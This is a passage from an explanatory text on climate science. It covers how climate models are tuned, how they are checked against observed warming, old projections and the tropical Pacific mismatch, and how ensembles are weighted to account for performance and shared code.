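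The average of 100 historical runs with the finished atmosphere model, each from a different starting state, followed the observed warming very closely. Mauritsen and Roeckner also used a simple two-layer climate model to calculate that, if they had kept the sensitivity at 7 °C, the simulated planet would have warmed about 0.5 °C too much. They could have cancelled this excess by more than doubling the cooling from aerosols, but simulated temperatures from the 1960s to the early 2000s would then have been too low.

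The published account lets users see that the model's sensitivity of 2.8 °C is not independent evidence that the true figure is near 3 °C, because the team chose the target. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply that they changed the sensitivity only to match past warming better, but this means that the 2.8 °C already incorporates information from the past record. They add that earlier generations of models include fewer very high sensitivities than would be expected from random variation in development. Other groups may also have dropped such versions without reporting it, though Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that nobody can tell how common this was.

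### Can the same data tune a model and confirm it?

Many climate scientists think that matching past warming can't count in a model's favour if the model was tuned to do so, because the group would have kept adjusting it until it matched. In 2012, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues argued more broadly that a model that failed to reproduce 20th-century warming would probably never be published, so success has lost its value as a measure of quality even where nobody tuned for it deliberately. They based their confidence on the understood physics of warming instead.

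The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagreed in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). They argued from Bayesian probability, in which evidence supports a hypothesis over its rivals to the extent that the hypothesis made the evidence more probable. For a model with uncertain parameters, the probability of the evidence is an average over all the plausible settings, weighted by how plausible each one is. The same calculation shows which settings to prefer and how well the model as a whole has done.

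Take two models, A and B, each with ten equally plausible settings. Four of A's settings reproduce the past warming, but only one of B's does. Both groups pick a setting that works, and the tuned models match the record equally well. A judge who began with no preference between them should now favour A:

$$P(A \mid \text{data}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

The data have served for both tuning and confirmation, and the judge has made no mistake. But if the judge started from 0.8 and applied the data again because A "also" matches the record after tuning, the figure would wrongly rise to 0.94 without new evidence.

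Steele and Werndl seem right about the logic, but their argument is hard to apply to a large climate model. In the example, the support for A comes from the share of its settings that worked, which cannot be inferred from the final match. Modelling groups rarely know this share, because they lack the computing time to try the whole range and usually stop once they find a good setting. The choice of range is also a matter of judgement. So someone who sees only the finished model has little reason to give it credit for matching its tuning targets.

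Knowing how a group matched its model to past warming makes it easier to judge what the match shows. GFDL's researchers found that they could make their frozen model's past warming more realistic by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but the size they needed was smaller than observations support. A match that requires an implausible setting counts against a model's structure. GFDL also explains on its website that the influence of aerosols on clouds has made it easier to produce different versions of the 20th century without much effect on the rest of the simulated climate. A match that is easier to get is weaker evidence for the model.

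Details that a model was not tuned to match can still be informative. The Max Planck team's calculation suggests that a model with a climate sensitivity of 7 °C and strong aerosol cooling could have matched the total warming but not its timing. Data that were not used at all in developing the model are even more informative, if any remain.

Tuning also affects comparisons between models. Schmidt and colleagues warn that if analysts give more weight to models that match a certain observation, and only some groups tuned their models to it, the weighted average will favour those groups' models whether or not their physics is better.

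### Ruling settings out

Modellers who tune by hand usually end up with one setting, which hides the others that would have done as well. In history matching, they instead discard the settings that conflict with observations and keep the rest.

Since they cannot run a full climate model at thousands of settings, they run it at a limited number and train an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the output at any other setting and estimates its own error. For each setting they then calculate

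$$I = \frac{|z - m|}{\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

where $z$ is the observation and $m$ is the emulator's prediction. The three terms under the root stand for uncertainty in the observation, in the emulator, and in the structure of the climate model, which would be imperfect even at its best setting. Modellers commonly reject a setting when $I$ is above 3.

Suppose the observed absorbed sunlight is 240 watts per square metre and the three uncertainties are 2, 1 and 2, so that the square root of the sum of their squares is 3. The modellers would keep a setting that gives 247, which scores 2.3, and reject one that gives 252, which scores 4. They then run the full model at some of the remaining settings, train a better emulator on the results and repeat the test. They may end up with many acceptable settings or with none, in which case the fault is in the model's structure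 and tuning can't fix it.

In *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the atmosphere part of a German climate model. They used machine learning to build the emulators, so that tuning would need fewer computationally demanding runs and depend less on the knowledge of a few experts. A group that adopts the method still has to tune the ocean and the coupled model. French modellers have combined history matching with the single-column stage, testing cloud parameters against very fine simulations before tuning the global model. This should make it harder to correct the energy budget with clouds that behave unrealistically.

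Both methods still require judgement, because someone must choose the observations and estimate the structural error, which is the least known quantity in the formula. If that estimate is too small, the method rejects good settings, and if it is too large, the method rejects almost nothing. Hourdin and colleagues also warn that if every centre used the same tool with the same targets, the models would agree more closely without being more accurate, and their smaller spread would understate the uncertainty.

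### What groups disclose

Modelling groups did not have to describe their tuning for CMIP5. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers saw tuning as tinkering, unfit for a scientific paper, and that some feared disclosing it would give arguments to people who reject climate projections. In October 2016 the climate scientists' blog RealClimate reported significant efforts to be more open about tuning in CMIP6.

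Hourdin and colleagues asked each group for a separate document on its tuning, covering all three levels of tuning, any use of the 20th-century trend, and any parameter that developers had to push to its limit. Schmidt and colleagues later asked only for a list of the targets, a list of the quantities that developers watched but did not tune to, and a clear statement about historical trends.

The compulsory model description in CMIP7 is too general to include a detailed record of tuning. Dunne and colleagues assume that groups will tune their models before the control run. They encourage, but do not require, each group to describe in detail how it brought its model to a steady state. To learn how a group tuned its model, users must rely mostly on what the group has chosen to publish.

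Even a good list of tuning targets leaves out the versions a group abandoned and the range of settings it tried. Anyone judging the model would need both for the Bayesian calculation. The Max Planck team published its notes on the settings and feedback in each experiment, so others can follow how the model's sensitivity fell from 7 °C to 2.8 °C. Hourdin and colleagues would like groups to go further and release two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. Users could then see how much of a projection depends on the tuning, but the group would have to rerun the experiments for every extra version.

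## Checking models against the observed past

Once a group has tuned and frozen its model, researchers can compare the simulations with the real climate. The table lists the main checks, ordered roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence about future warming.

| Check | What researchers compare | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average present climate | Simulated and observed maps of temperature, rain, cloud and so on | Whether the model has gross errors | Groups tune to it, and it depends little on how the climate responds to forcing |
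| Warming since 1850 | The historical run and the instrumental record | How the model responds to forcing that really occurred | Modellers know the answer in advance, and the cooling from aerosols is uncertain |
| Distant past climates | Simulations of ice ages or warm periods, and traces in ice, sediments and fossils | How the model responds to very large changes | Both the forcing and the temperatures are uncertain |
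| Single processes | For example, simulated and observed cooling after a volcanic eruption | Whether a particular feedback is realistic | Covers only part of the response |
| Old projections | Published projections and the climate that followed | Whether the model predicted something nobody could have tuned it to match | The models are old and the warming so far is modest |

A large volcanic eruption is the closest thing climate scientists have to an experiment on the whole planet. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, its haze cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C. Cooler air holds less water vapour, which weakens the greenhouse effect and adds to the cooling. If a model reproduces the cooling but not the drop in water vapour, two of its errors must be cancelling, and satellite measurements of humidity can reveal them. But the haze clears within a few years, too soon to test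 the slow response of the deep ocean.

Ice ages were much larger and longer climate changes. About 20,000 years ago, the Earth was several degrees colder and the air held about a third less CO2 than in 1850. Internal variability can't explain that much cooling, and scientists have used the period to test some models with very high climate sensitivity. However, ice sheets covered much of North America then, so the feedbacks differed from those in a warming world.

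### Why a good score on the present climate is weak evidence

Take two versions of the one-line energy balance model. Both reflect 30% of sunlight today and have a surface temperature of 15 °C. In version A the reflected share never changes. In version B it falls by half a percentage point for each degree of warming, because ice melts and clouds thin. At 15 °C, each degree of warming makes either planet radiate about 3.3 watts per square metre more, but version B also absorbs about 1.7 watts more sunlight. A forcing of 4 watts per square metre therefore warms them by

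$$\Delta T_A = \frac{4}{3.3} \approx 1.2\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C} \qquad\qquad \Delta T_B = \frac{4}{3.3 - 1.7} = 2.5\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Both versions match today's temperature perfectly, yet one warms twice as much as the other. To tell them apart, an analyst has to observe how reflection changes with temperature, for instance between warm and cool years.

A poor match with observations can be more informative than a good one. For example, a model that simulates hardly any summer sea ice in today's Arctic is unsuitable for projecting how fast that ice will melt.

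### Old projections that have come due

The most thorough test of old projections is by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They tested 17 projections, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and the main one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They also examined the 2007 IPCC report but left it out of the main count because ten years of observations were too few. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the projection's end. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

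Ten of the 17 passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But some had assumed emissions quite unlike the real ones, so the researchers also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times} \, \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in human forcing over the same period, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled CO2, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. Of the 17, 14 passed on this measure.

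The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible of their three, overestimated the subsequent warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Correcting for that difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. The gap has since narrowed. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives trends since 1984 of 0.29 °C per decade for Scenario B and 0.23 °C for the observations.

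Correcting for forcing is a fair way to test a model's physics, because climate modellers can't be expected to foresee treaties, recessions and new technologies. The correction can also count against a model. Several models from the 1970s ignored the heat the ocean absorbs, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every gas except CO2, which made their forcing too weak. These errors roughly cancelled, so one projection from 1970 matched the observed temperature but failed after the correction.

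The 14 passes are limited evidence that the models were accurate, though, because nobody measured past forcing directly, and the uncertainty in it makes the corrected test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the typical projection did not become more accurate, and the higher pass rate is probably due partly to wider error margins. The method also assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. That assumption breaks down in Hansen's Scenario C, where forcing levels off after 2000, and Scenario C failed the corrected test although A and B, from the same model, passed it.

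The 17 projections are not all independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group. Most of the projections came from simple energy balance models, including the main ones in the first three IPCC reports. Their success is good evidence that scientists understood the basic link between forcing and global temperature, but it doesn't test whether a modern model correctly predicts where rain falls. A government that had planned for Scenario B would have faced the full 54% error, whatever its cause.

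### The record warmth of 2023–2025

The global temperature reached a record high in 2023 and a higher one in 2024, at 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Zeke Hausfather compared three generations of climate models with observations up to October 2025. The result depends heavily on the period compared.

| Models | Average model compared with observed warming since 1970 | Compared with recent warming |
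|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, run around 2004 | About right | Too slow: for trends that start after about 2003, observations lie above the model range |
| CMIP5, run around 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow: observations lie above the model range for the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, run around 2020 | About 23% too fast | About right for trends that start in the mid-2000s, slightly too slow after that |

Over the past 15 years the world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade, but that period began with a strong La Niña, which naturally cools the tropical Pacific, and ended soon after an El Niño, which warms it. Hausfather cites an estimate of about 0.27 °C per decade for human-caused warming, and thinks it is too early to say which generation of models was right. Scientists have reason to be careful, because the surface also warmed more slowly than models projected between 1998 and 2012, and much of that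 "hiatus" turned out to come from internal variability and measurement errors.

Internal variability may also have distorted tests over longer periods. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a statistical filter to remove its effect. They found that variability had reduced warming in recent decades, which made sensitive models look worse than they were. They trained the filter to recognise variability using climate models, so it may inherit the models' errors.

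The planet's energy imbalance is less affected by where the ocean stores its heat, and models have underestimated it. According to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, the imbalance averaged 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–18 and 1.12 in 2013–25. Mauritsen and colleagues found in a 2025 paper, reported in the Earth science magazine Eos, that the imbalance was almost double what models had predicted. They suspect that the Earth is reflecting less sunlight, and that models mishandle aerosols or the pattern of sea surface temperatures.

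### The clearest failures

The most serious known mismatch between models and observations is in the temperature pattern of the tropical Pacific. The west is warmer than the east, and in most models this contrast shrinks as greenhouse gases build up. But it has grown since 1979, because parts of the east have cooled. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, examined 495 simulations of 1979–2023. The contrast grew as much as the average observational estimate in only one simulation, and more than the lowest estimate in only 20.

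The Southern Ocean has also cooled slightly since 1979, while most models simulate warming. Antarctic sea ice expanded for about 35 years and then shrank to record lows. Some researchers argued that the recent loss brings observations back into agreement with models, but Roach and Polvani (2026) examined many CMIP6 simulations and disagreed.

The errors affect the simulated climate far from these oceans. Cool water in the eastern Pacific encourages low cloud, which reflects sunlight, so models that warm this region too much tend to warm the whole planet too much. The pattern also affects storms and rainfall on several continents.

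Models do much better elsewhere. Simpson and colleagues reviewed 27 trends and rated 10 as successes, including global temperature, total water vapour in the air and marine heatwaves. For seven trends, models got the direction right but the size wrong or possibly wrong. Six were clear discrepancies and four were uncertain. These counts can't be read as a pass rate, because failures are easier to publish and anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

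### Chance, wrong forcing or wrong response

Researchers have to rule out bad observations and unfair comparisons before concluding that a model is wrong. Missing data led one study to report, contrary to the models, that the coldest winter days in the northern mid-latitudes were getting colder. Weather stations in the warmer part of the region had stopped reporting. When researchers allowed for this, the observations showed slight warming, well within the model range.

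Three main explanations then remain. The first is internal variability. The Earth has had only one history, so researchers must compare it with individual model runs and not with the average, in which the fluctuations cancel out. *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern* (Wills and colleagues, 2022) did this with 16 large initial-condition ensembles and put the probability that simulated variability could explain the observed ocean and air pressure trends below 5%. *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific* (Byrne, Seager and Smerdon, 2026) examined 337 runs from 14 models. The models that could match the Pacific trends had unrealistically large fluctuations, which overcame a forced response in the wrong direction.

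These tests rely on models to estimate the size of natural fluctuations, and those estimates are in doubt. Statistical methods can instead try to separate the forced change from variability in the observations. Jnglin Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies*, found that such methods disagree. Those influenced most by climate models during training attribute the mismatch between models and observations mainly to variability, while those with less model bias attribute it mainly to the forced change. The researchers reasonably prefer the second answer, since a method trained on models of doubtful accuracy is poorly suited to testing them. However, the methods they prefer give noisier estimates.

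A model can still get the forced change wrong because the forcing it was given is wrong. CMIP6 models captured the weakening of northern summer storm tracks that CMIP5 models missed, perhaps because CMIP6 used different aerosol data. Researchers suspect that the errors in the Pacific and Southern Ocean involve aerosols, the loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the fresh water from melting ice sheets that conventional models omit.

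Otherwise the models respond wrongly to the right forcing. In *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the German ICON model with grid spacing of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere. It reproduced the cooling in both regions over 1979–2014. In the simulation, stronger winds and shifting currents remove heat from the Pacific side of the Southern Ocean. Winds carry the cooling towards the equator, and low clouds off Peru and Chile amplify it. In most CMIP models, these clouds respond too weakly, and the ocean grid is coarser than the spacing of about 10 km needed to resolve the small eddies involved.

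This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a single run. Kang and colleagues calculated that the run's cooling was barely within the 95% range of the model's own variability, so it could still be due to chance. An earlier comparison of seven high-resolution models found that a finer grid did not consistently help. Overall, chance alone looks unlikely to explain the problem. The models' wrong response to forcing is probably part of it, but nobody has yet cleanly separated that from errors in the forcing itself. Dunne and colleagues made the sea surface pattern one of the four research questions behind CMIP7.

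### Automated evaluation and the trouble with one score

Modelling centres have usually evaluated their own models with their own methods, and the results often came too late for IPCC authors to use. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared system for CMIP7. It is designed to automatically compare new model output with reference observations when a centre publishes it in the archive, and to post the results online. Centres can also run the system privately before publishing, to catch mistakes.

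The framework combines four existing software packages. ESMValTool and PMP mainly cover the physical climate, ILAMB covers land, and IOMB covers the ocean. The first version calculates 25 diagnostics from monthly averages, such as the seasonal cycle of sea ice, the effect of clouds on radiation, and the relation between plant growth and temperature. It leaves out ocean heat content and the spread among a model's runs because none of the packages had code for them. It reports climate sensitivity but doesn't grade it, because there is no direct observation to compare it with.

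A metric in this system is a single statistic, such as the average error in rainfall, and a score converts one or more metrics to a scale from 0 to 1. Combining scores is convenient but can hide a model's weaknesses. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for temperature, rain and wind but 0.3 for how clouds respond to warmer water, while model B scores 0.75 for all four. Both average 0.75, but B is the better choice for studying the Pacific. The average also depends on the mix of tests. If an evaluator adds three more temperature measures, A moves ahead although neither model has changed. A modelling centre could also tune its model to raise the combined score, improving only the quantities that carry the most weight in it.

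Hoffman and colleagues avoid ranking models directly and want users to choose the diagnostics that suit their needs. This is the right approach, but it leaves the hardest judgement to users, many of whom have never built a climate model.

### Which errors disqualify a model

How much a model's error matters depends on whether it carries over into the result. If a model is 1 °C too cold everywhere, the error disappears when an analyst subtracts the past temperature from the future one, so it may be tolerable for projecting warming. It is much more serious for estimating when ice will melt or how often a city will exceed 35 °C, because these depend on the actual temperature.

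A model can match observations for the wrong reason, which can also disqualify it. In CMIP5, only simulations that warmed the planet too much reproduced the observed loss of Arctic sea ice. These simulations lost too little ice per degree of warming, so they would probably overestimate the ice left at 2 °C. One of the framework's diagnostics checks ice loss per degree directly.

A mismatch over 10 or 15 years is rarely enough to reject a model, as the hiatus showed. The case for rejecting it is stronger if the error persists with different start dates and observational datasets, is larger than internal variability allows, and affects a process on which the projection depends. The Pacific error meets these conditions for projections of regional rainfall over the next few decades. But almost all the models share it, so discarding the worst ones would not solve the problem. Water planners in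 affected regions should also consider a future in which the Pacific contrast keeps growing, though hardly any model produces one.

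## Combining models that share code and assumptions

The usual way to combine the models in an ensemble is to weight them equally and take the average, which climate scientists call model democracy. The average serves as the best estimate of, say, a region's future warming, and the spread between models serves as the uncertainty. According to Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, this practice assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and that their range matches what scientists believe the uncertainty to be. Strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds. Nobody designed the ensemble to meet them, since CMIP takes results from any centre with the means and interest to take part.

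Averaging still helps, for a reason that does not depend on independence. If $x_i$ is the result of model $i$, $\bar{x}$ the average of $n$ models and $y$ the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y)^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the models' average equals their mean squared error minus their variance. Suppose three models give 2, 3 and 5 °C and the truth is 3 °C. The average is off by 0.33 °C, while the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single model is 1.29 °C. One model was exactly right, but nobody could have picked it in advance. A single model is even less likely to beat the average across a world map, because the best model for Brazil may be among the worst for Siberia. The average therefore usually matches maps of the present climate better than most single models do.

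If every model is 1 °C too warm, the spread between them is zero and their average is also 1 °C too warm. Averaging cancels out the models' fluctuations too, so the result is smoother than a real climate and has fewer extremes than any of the models or the Earth.

### Two ways to read the spread

In the truth-plus-error view, each model's result is the truth plus a random error of its own. In the common-population view, the real climate is one more draw from the same population as the models. The two views give very different errors for the average of the models. The errors in the table are calculated for independent models whose results have a standard deviation of 1 °C.

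| Number of models | Typical error of the average, truth-plus-error | Typical error of the average, common population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 °C | 1.41 °C |
| 5 | 0.45 °C | 1.10 °C |
| 30 | 0.18 °C | 1.02 °C |
| 100 | 0.10 °C | 1.00 °C |

In the truth-plus-error view, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ models is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models, so modellers could make the average as accurate as they liked by adding models. In the common-population view, it is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. Adding models locates the centre of the population more precisely, but the Earth itself typically lies about $\sigma$ from that centre, and most of the benefit comes from the first few models.

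The choice of view also changes what a user should conclude from the same 30 results. The 90% range for the truth extends about 0.3 °C either side of the average in the truth-plus-error view and about 1.7 °C in the common-population view. A 2024 study by Li and Cummins, cited in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026), weighted 31 models by their consistency with a common climate sensitivity and got a 95% range of 3.18 to 3.44 °C. The IPCC's "likely" range is 2.5 to 4 °C. The study's narrow range applies to the Earth only if the Earth's climate sensitivity is very near the models' common centre.

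The evidence is against a pure truth-plus-error view. In a review of the subject, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) report that the average of the CMIP3 models did not get steadily closer to observations as researchers added models. They note that the view makes some sense for long-term averages, which a perfect model should reproduce. It makes less sense for a series of yearly temperatures, whose order even a perfect model would not reproduce. The common-population view can also fail, because it assumes that the Earth could plausibly have been one of the models, which is false if all the models lack the same process.

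### Thirty models that count as three

Errors that models share do not average out. Suppose every model has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average then contains $n$ terms for single models and $n(n-1)$ terms for pairs:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

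The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent models whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated models. With 30 models and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, it is $30/(1 + 29 \times 0.3)$, or about 3. With 100 models it rises only to 3.3, and it cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

Shared code is only one source of correlation between models' errors. In the common-population view, even independently built models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, because analysts measure all of them against the same Earth. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily indicate copying.

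Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 CMIP3 models were equivalent to about eight independent ones, based on how similar their errors were. To learn where such similarity comes from, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman's *Climate model genealogy* (2013) grouped models into a family tree using the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their control runs. Most models were closely related to their predecessors, and models that shared components tended to be close together in the tree. Boé later counted shared components directly and found that even one identical component, whether the atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice, made two models' results measurably more similar.

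The most complete family tree of climate models is based on code rather than output. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used publications and modelling centres' websites to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. They focused on the atmosphere, which includes the clouds, and found 12 main families. The largest descends from the Community Climate Model (CCM), developed at NCAR in the United States. According to the supplement to a 2022 draft, this family had 3 model configurations in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6. According to the draft itself, the three largest families made up 50% of all configurations in CMIP3, 52% in CMIP5 and 70% in CMIP6.

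A model family can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. CCM's descendants have public source code, and many European centres can license the weather model behind another large family. Models with private code have few relatives. Weighting every configuration equally therefore gives extra influence to groups that share their code, although sharing is otherwise good scientific practice.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, reports in a summary of the published study that weighting by family lowers the average climate sensitivity of CMIP6 by about 0.25 °C and hardly changes that of CMIP5. All six models from the British Hadley Centre's family have above-average sensitivity, as do a similar number from the CCM family. In the draft, weighting by code cut the difference in average sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6 from 0.47 to 0.06 °C. Some of that reduction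 comes from errors or differences that cancel. The same weighting widened the gap between the two phases in both the forcing from CO2 and the overall feedback, and these changes push sensitivity in opposite directions. Over-represented families probably explain part of the rise in sensitivity, as Kuma and colleagues say, but the near-zero gap doesn't prove that they explain all of it.

Shared ancestry is also an unreliable guide to how a model will behave. Climate sensitivities vary widely within the CCM family, which includes CESM2 and NorESM2. Groups that inherit the same code tune it separately and often replace parts of it.

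### Does agreement confirm a projection?

Whether agreement between models is a reason for confidence depends on why they agree. Users often treat it as one because, if 30 models all show a region drying, it seems unlikely that all 30 are wrong.

Suppose a judge starts out undecided about the drying, and each model gets the direction of change right 60% of the time. If the models are independent, all 30 are $1.5^{30}$ times more likely to show drying if it is real than if it is not, so their agreement should move the judge to odds of about 190,000 to 1. If the 30 are exact copies, they always agree, so their agreement adds nothing to one model's result and the judge should be only 60% confident.

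Wendy Parker argued in a 2011 paper that agreement between climate models increases confidence in a hypothesis only to the extent that the models would be less likely to agree if the hypothesis were false. Agreement would also be good evidence if scientists could show that at least one model in the ensemble was probably right about the matter, since a correct model would not agree with the others on a falsehood. Parker found that scientists usually had shown neither. Climate models share methods, simplifications and gaps in knowledge, so they may agree on something false.

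The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd replied that scientists rarely rely on agreement between models alone. Climate models share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat, but make different assumptions about clouds, ice and oceans. The models reproduce many kinds of observation, and scientists have separate evidence for many of the models' parts, such as laboratory measurements of how gases absorb radiation. Lloyd argues that when varied models with the same core all succeed, their success supports the core, much as varied experiments support a theory better than one experiment repeated.

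Lloyd's argument is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because the core has much support outside the models. It is weaker for claims about rainfall in one region, which depend on parameterisations that nobody can test as directly. The tropical Pacific shows that Parker's worry is justified, because almost all the models agree about the recent change in its temperature contrast and are wrong.

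### A rule that counts both performance and copies

If some models are poor and others are near-copies, one can give them smaller votes. Knutti and colleagues propose this weight for model $i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

$D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s output and observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between its output and that of model $j$. The numerator shrinks as $D_i$ grows. The denominator counts the models in the ensemble that are similar to model $i$, including itself. The constant $\sigma_D$ sets how quickly a poor match to observations reduces a model's weight, and $\sigma_S$ sets how similar two models must be to count as copies. Analysts then scale the weights to add up to one.

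Take two near-copies that project 5 °C of warming and a distinct model that projects 3 °C. Equal votes give

$$\frac{5+5+3}{3} = 4.33\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Now suppose that all three match observations equally well. For each copy, the distance to its twin is close to zero, so the denominator is about 2 and the weight about one half. The distinct model has no close neighbour and keeps a weight of about 1:

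$$\frac{0.5\times 5+0.5\times 5+1\times 3}{0.5+0.5+1} = 4.0\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Adding a third copy would leave this at 4.0 °C, while the equal-vote average would rise to 4.5 °C.

Performance changes the result further. Suppose the copies are at a distance of 1.0 from the observations and the distinct model at 0.5. The answer then depends on $\sigma_D$:

| $\sigma_D$ | Combined share of the two copies | Weighted warming |
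|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3.09 °C |
| 1 | 32% | 3.64 °C |
| 2 | 45% | 3.91 °C |

A small $\sigma_D$ puts nearly all the weight on the best match, while a large one weights good and bad matches almost equally. Every row uses the same models and observations, so changing $\sigma_D$ alone moves the projection by 0.8 °C. The chosen value therefore needs a good justification.

The rule also keeps models with many runs from dominating an ensemble, a problem that has grown as centres run large initial-condition ensembles. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of weighting schemes suitable for incorporating large ensembles*, added 200 runs of three models to an 88-run CMIP5 ensemble. When every run was weighted equally, those three models had about 70% of the total weight and dominated the estimate of uncertainty. Weighting by performance alone did not help, because every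 run of a good model gets a high weight. When the researchers divided each model's weight among its runs, the three models' share fell below 10%.

Knutti and colleagues also found that their nine regional measures, chosen to judge performance, sometimes placed two runs of one model as far apart as two different models, because internal variability affects regional climate so much. Long-term global maps of temperature and air pressure were much better for identifying runs of the same model. Analysts can set $\sigma_S$ by checking whether the rule recognises copies they already know about. In this study, the results depended only weakly on the value of $\sigma_S$.

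A more serious problem with output distance is that it can penalise models for being accurate. Two groups may build their models independently and both come close to the truth, but because their outputs are similar, the rule will treat them partly as copies. It would also penalise agreement if all models improved. Weighting by code avoids this, but it reduces the weight of a scheme that many centres adopted because it works well. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that models need to be independent only where observations leave room for doubt. For example, all models should solve the same equations of fluid motion, and this should not count as copying.

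### Testing weights on a model that plays the Earth

To choose $\sigma_D$, researchers use a perfect-model test:

1. They pick one model and treat its simulated past as if it were the observations.
2. They weight the other models by how well they match that past.
3. They use the weighted ensemble to predict the chosen model's future, with a 5–95% range.
4. They check whether the chosen model's actual future falls within the range.
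5. They repeat this with each model in turn.

A 5–95% range should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, the weights are overconfident and $\sigma_D$ is too small.

Knutti and colleagues tried this on September Arctic sea ice. Weighting models equally makes little sense there, because some models have almost no summer ice today and others have more in 2100 than satellites observe now. The researchers weighted models by the amount of ice, its trend, and the average and variability of surface temperature. Choosing $\sigma_D$ only by how well the best estimates correlated with the outcomes would have given a very small value and ranges that were too narrow. The test required a value of at least 0.37. With that value, the weighted projection for a moderate-emissions scenario was close to ice-free in September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4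 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

Even 0.37 may be too small. The ensemble contained several runs of some models, so when one run stood in for the real Earth, the other runs of the same model made it unrealistically easy to predict. Repeating the test with only one model per institution gave 0.57, which widened the ranges by about 20%. Knutti and colleagues kept 0.37 as their standard, arguing that the larger value might be too cautious because it accommodates models with extreme behaviour. A user who worries more about surprises than about vague projections could reasonably prefer 0.57.

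Weighting can widen a projection as well as narrow it. In *Quantifying uncertainty in European climate projections using combined performance-independence weighting*, Brunner, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) applied a similar rule to projections of European summers under very high emissions. For Mediterranean warming by the end of the century, the middle half of the projections was almost 25% narrower than with equal weights, and the average was 0.35 °C higher. In Northern Europe the middle half grew wider by almost a third, because models at both extremes matched observations well. Central Europe hardly changed. The weights improved predictions in perfect-model tests, but much of the Mediterranean shift came from sharply reducing the weights of about a fifth of the models, most of them from NASA's GISS family, so misjudging that family would undo much of the result.

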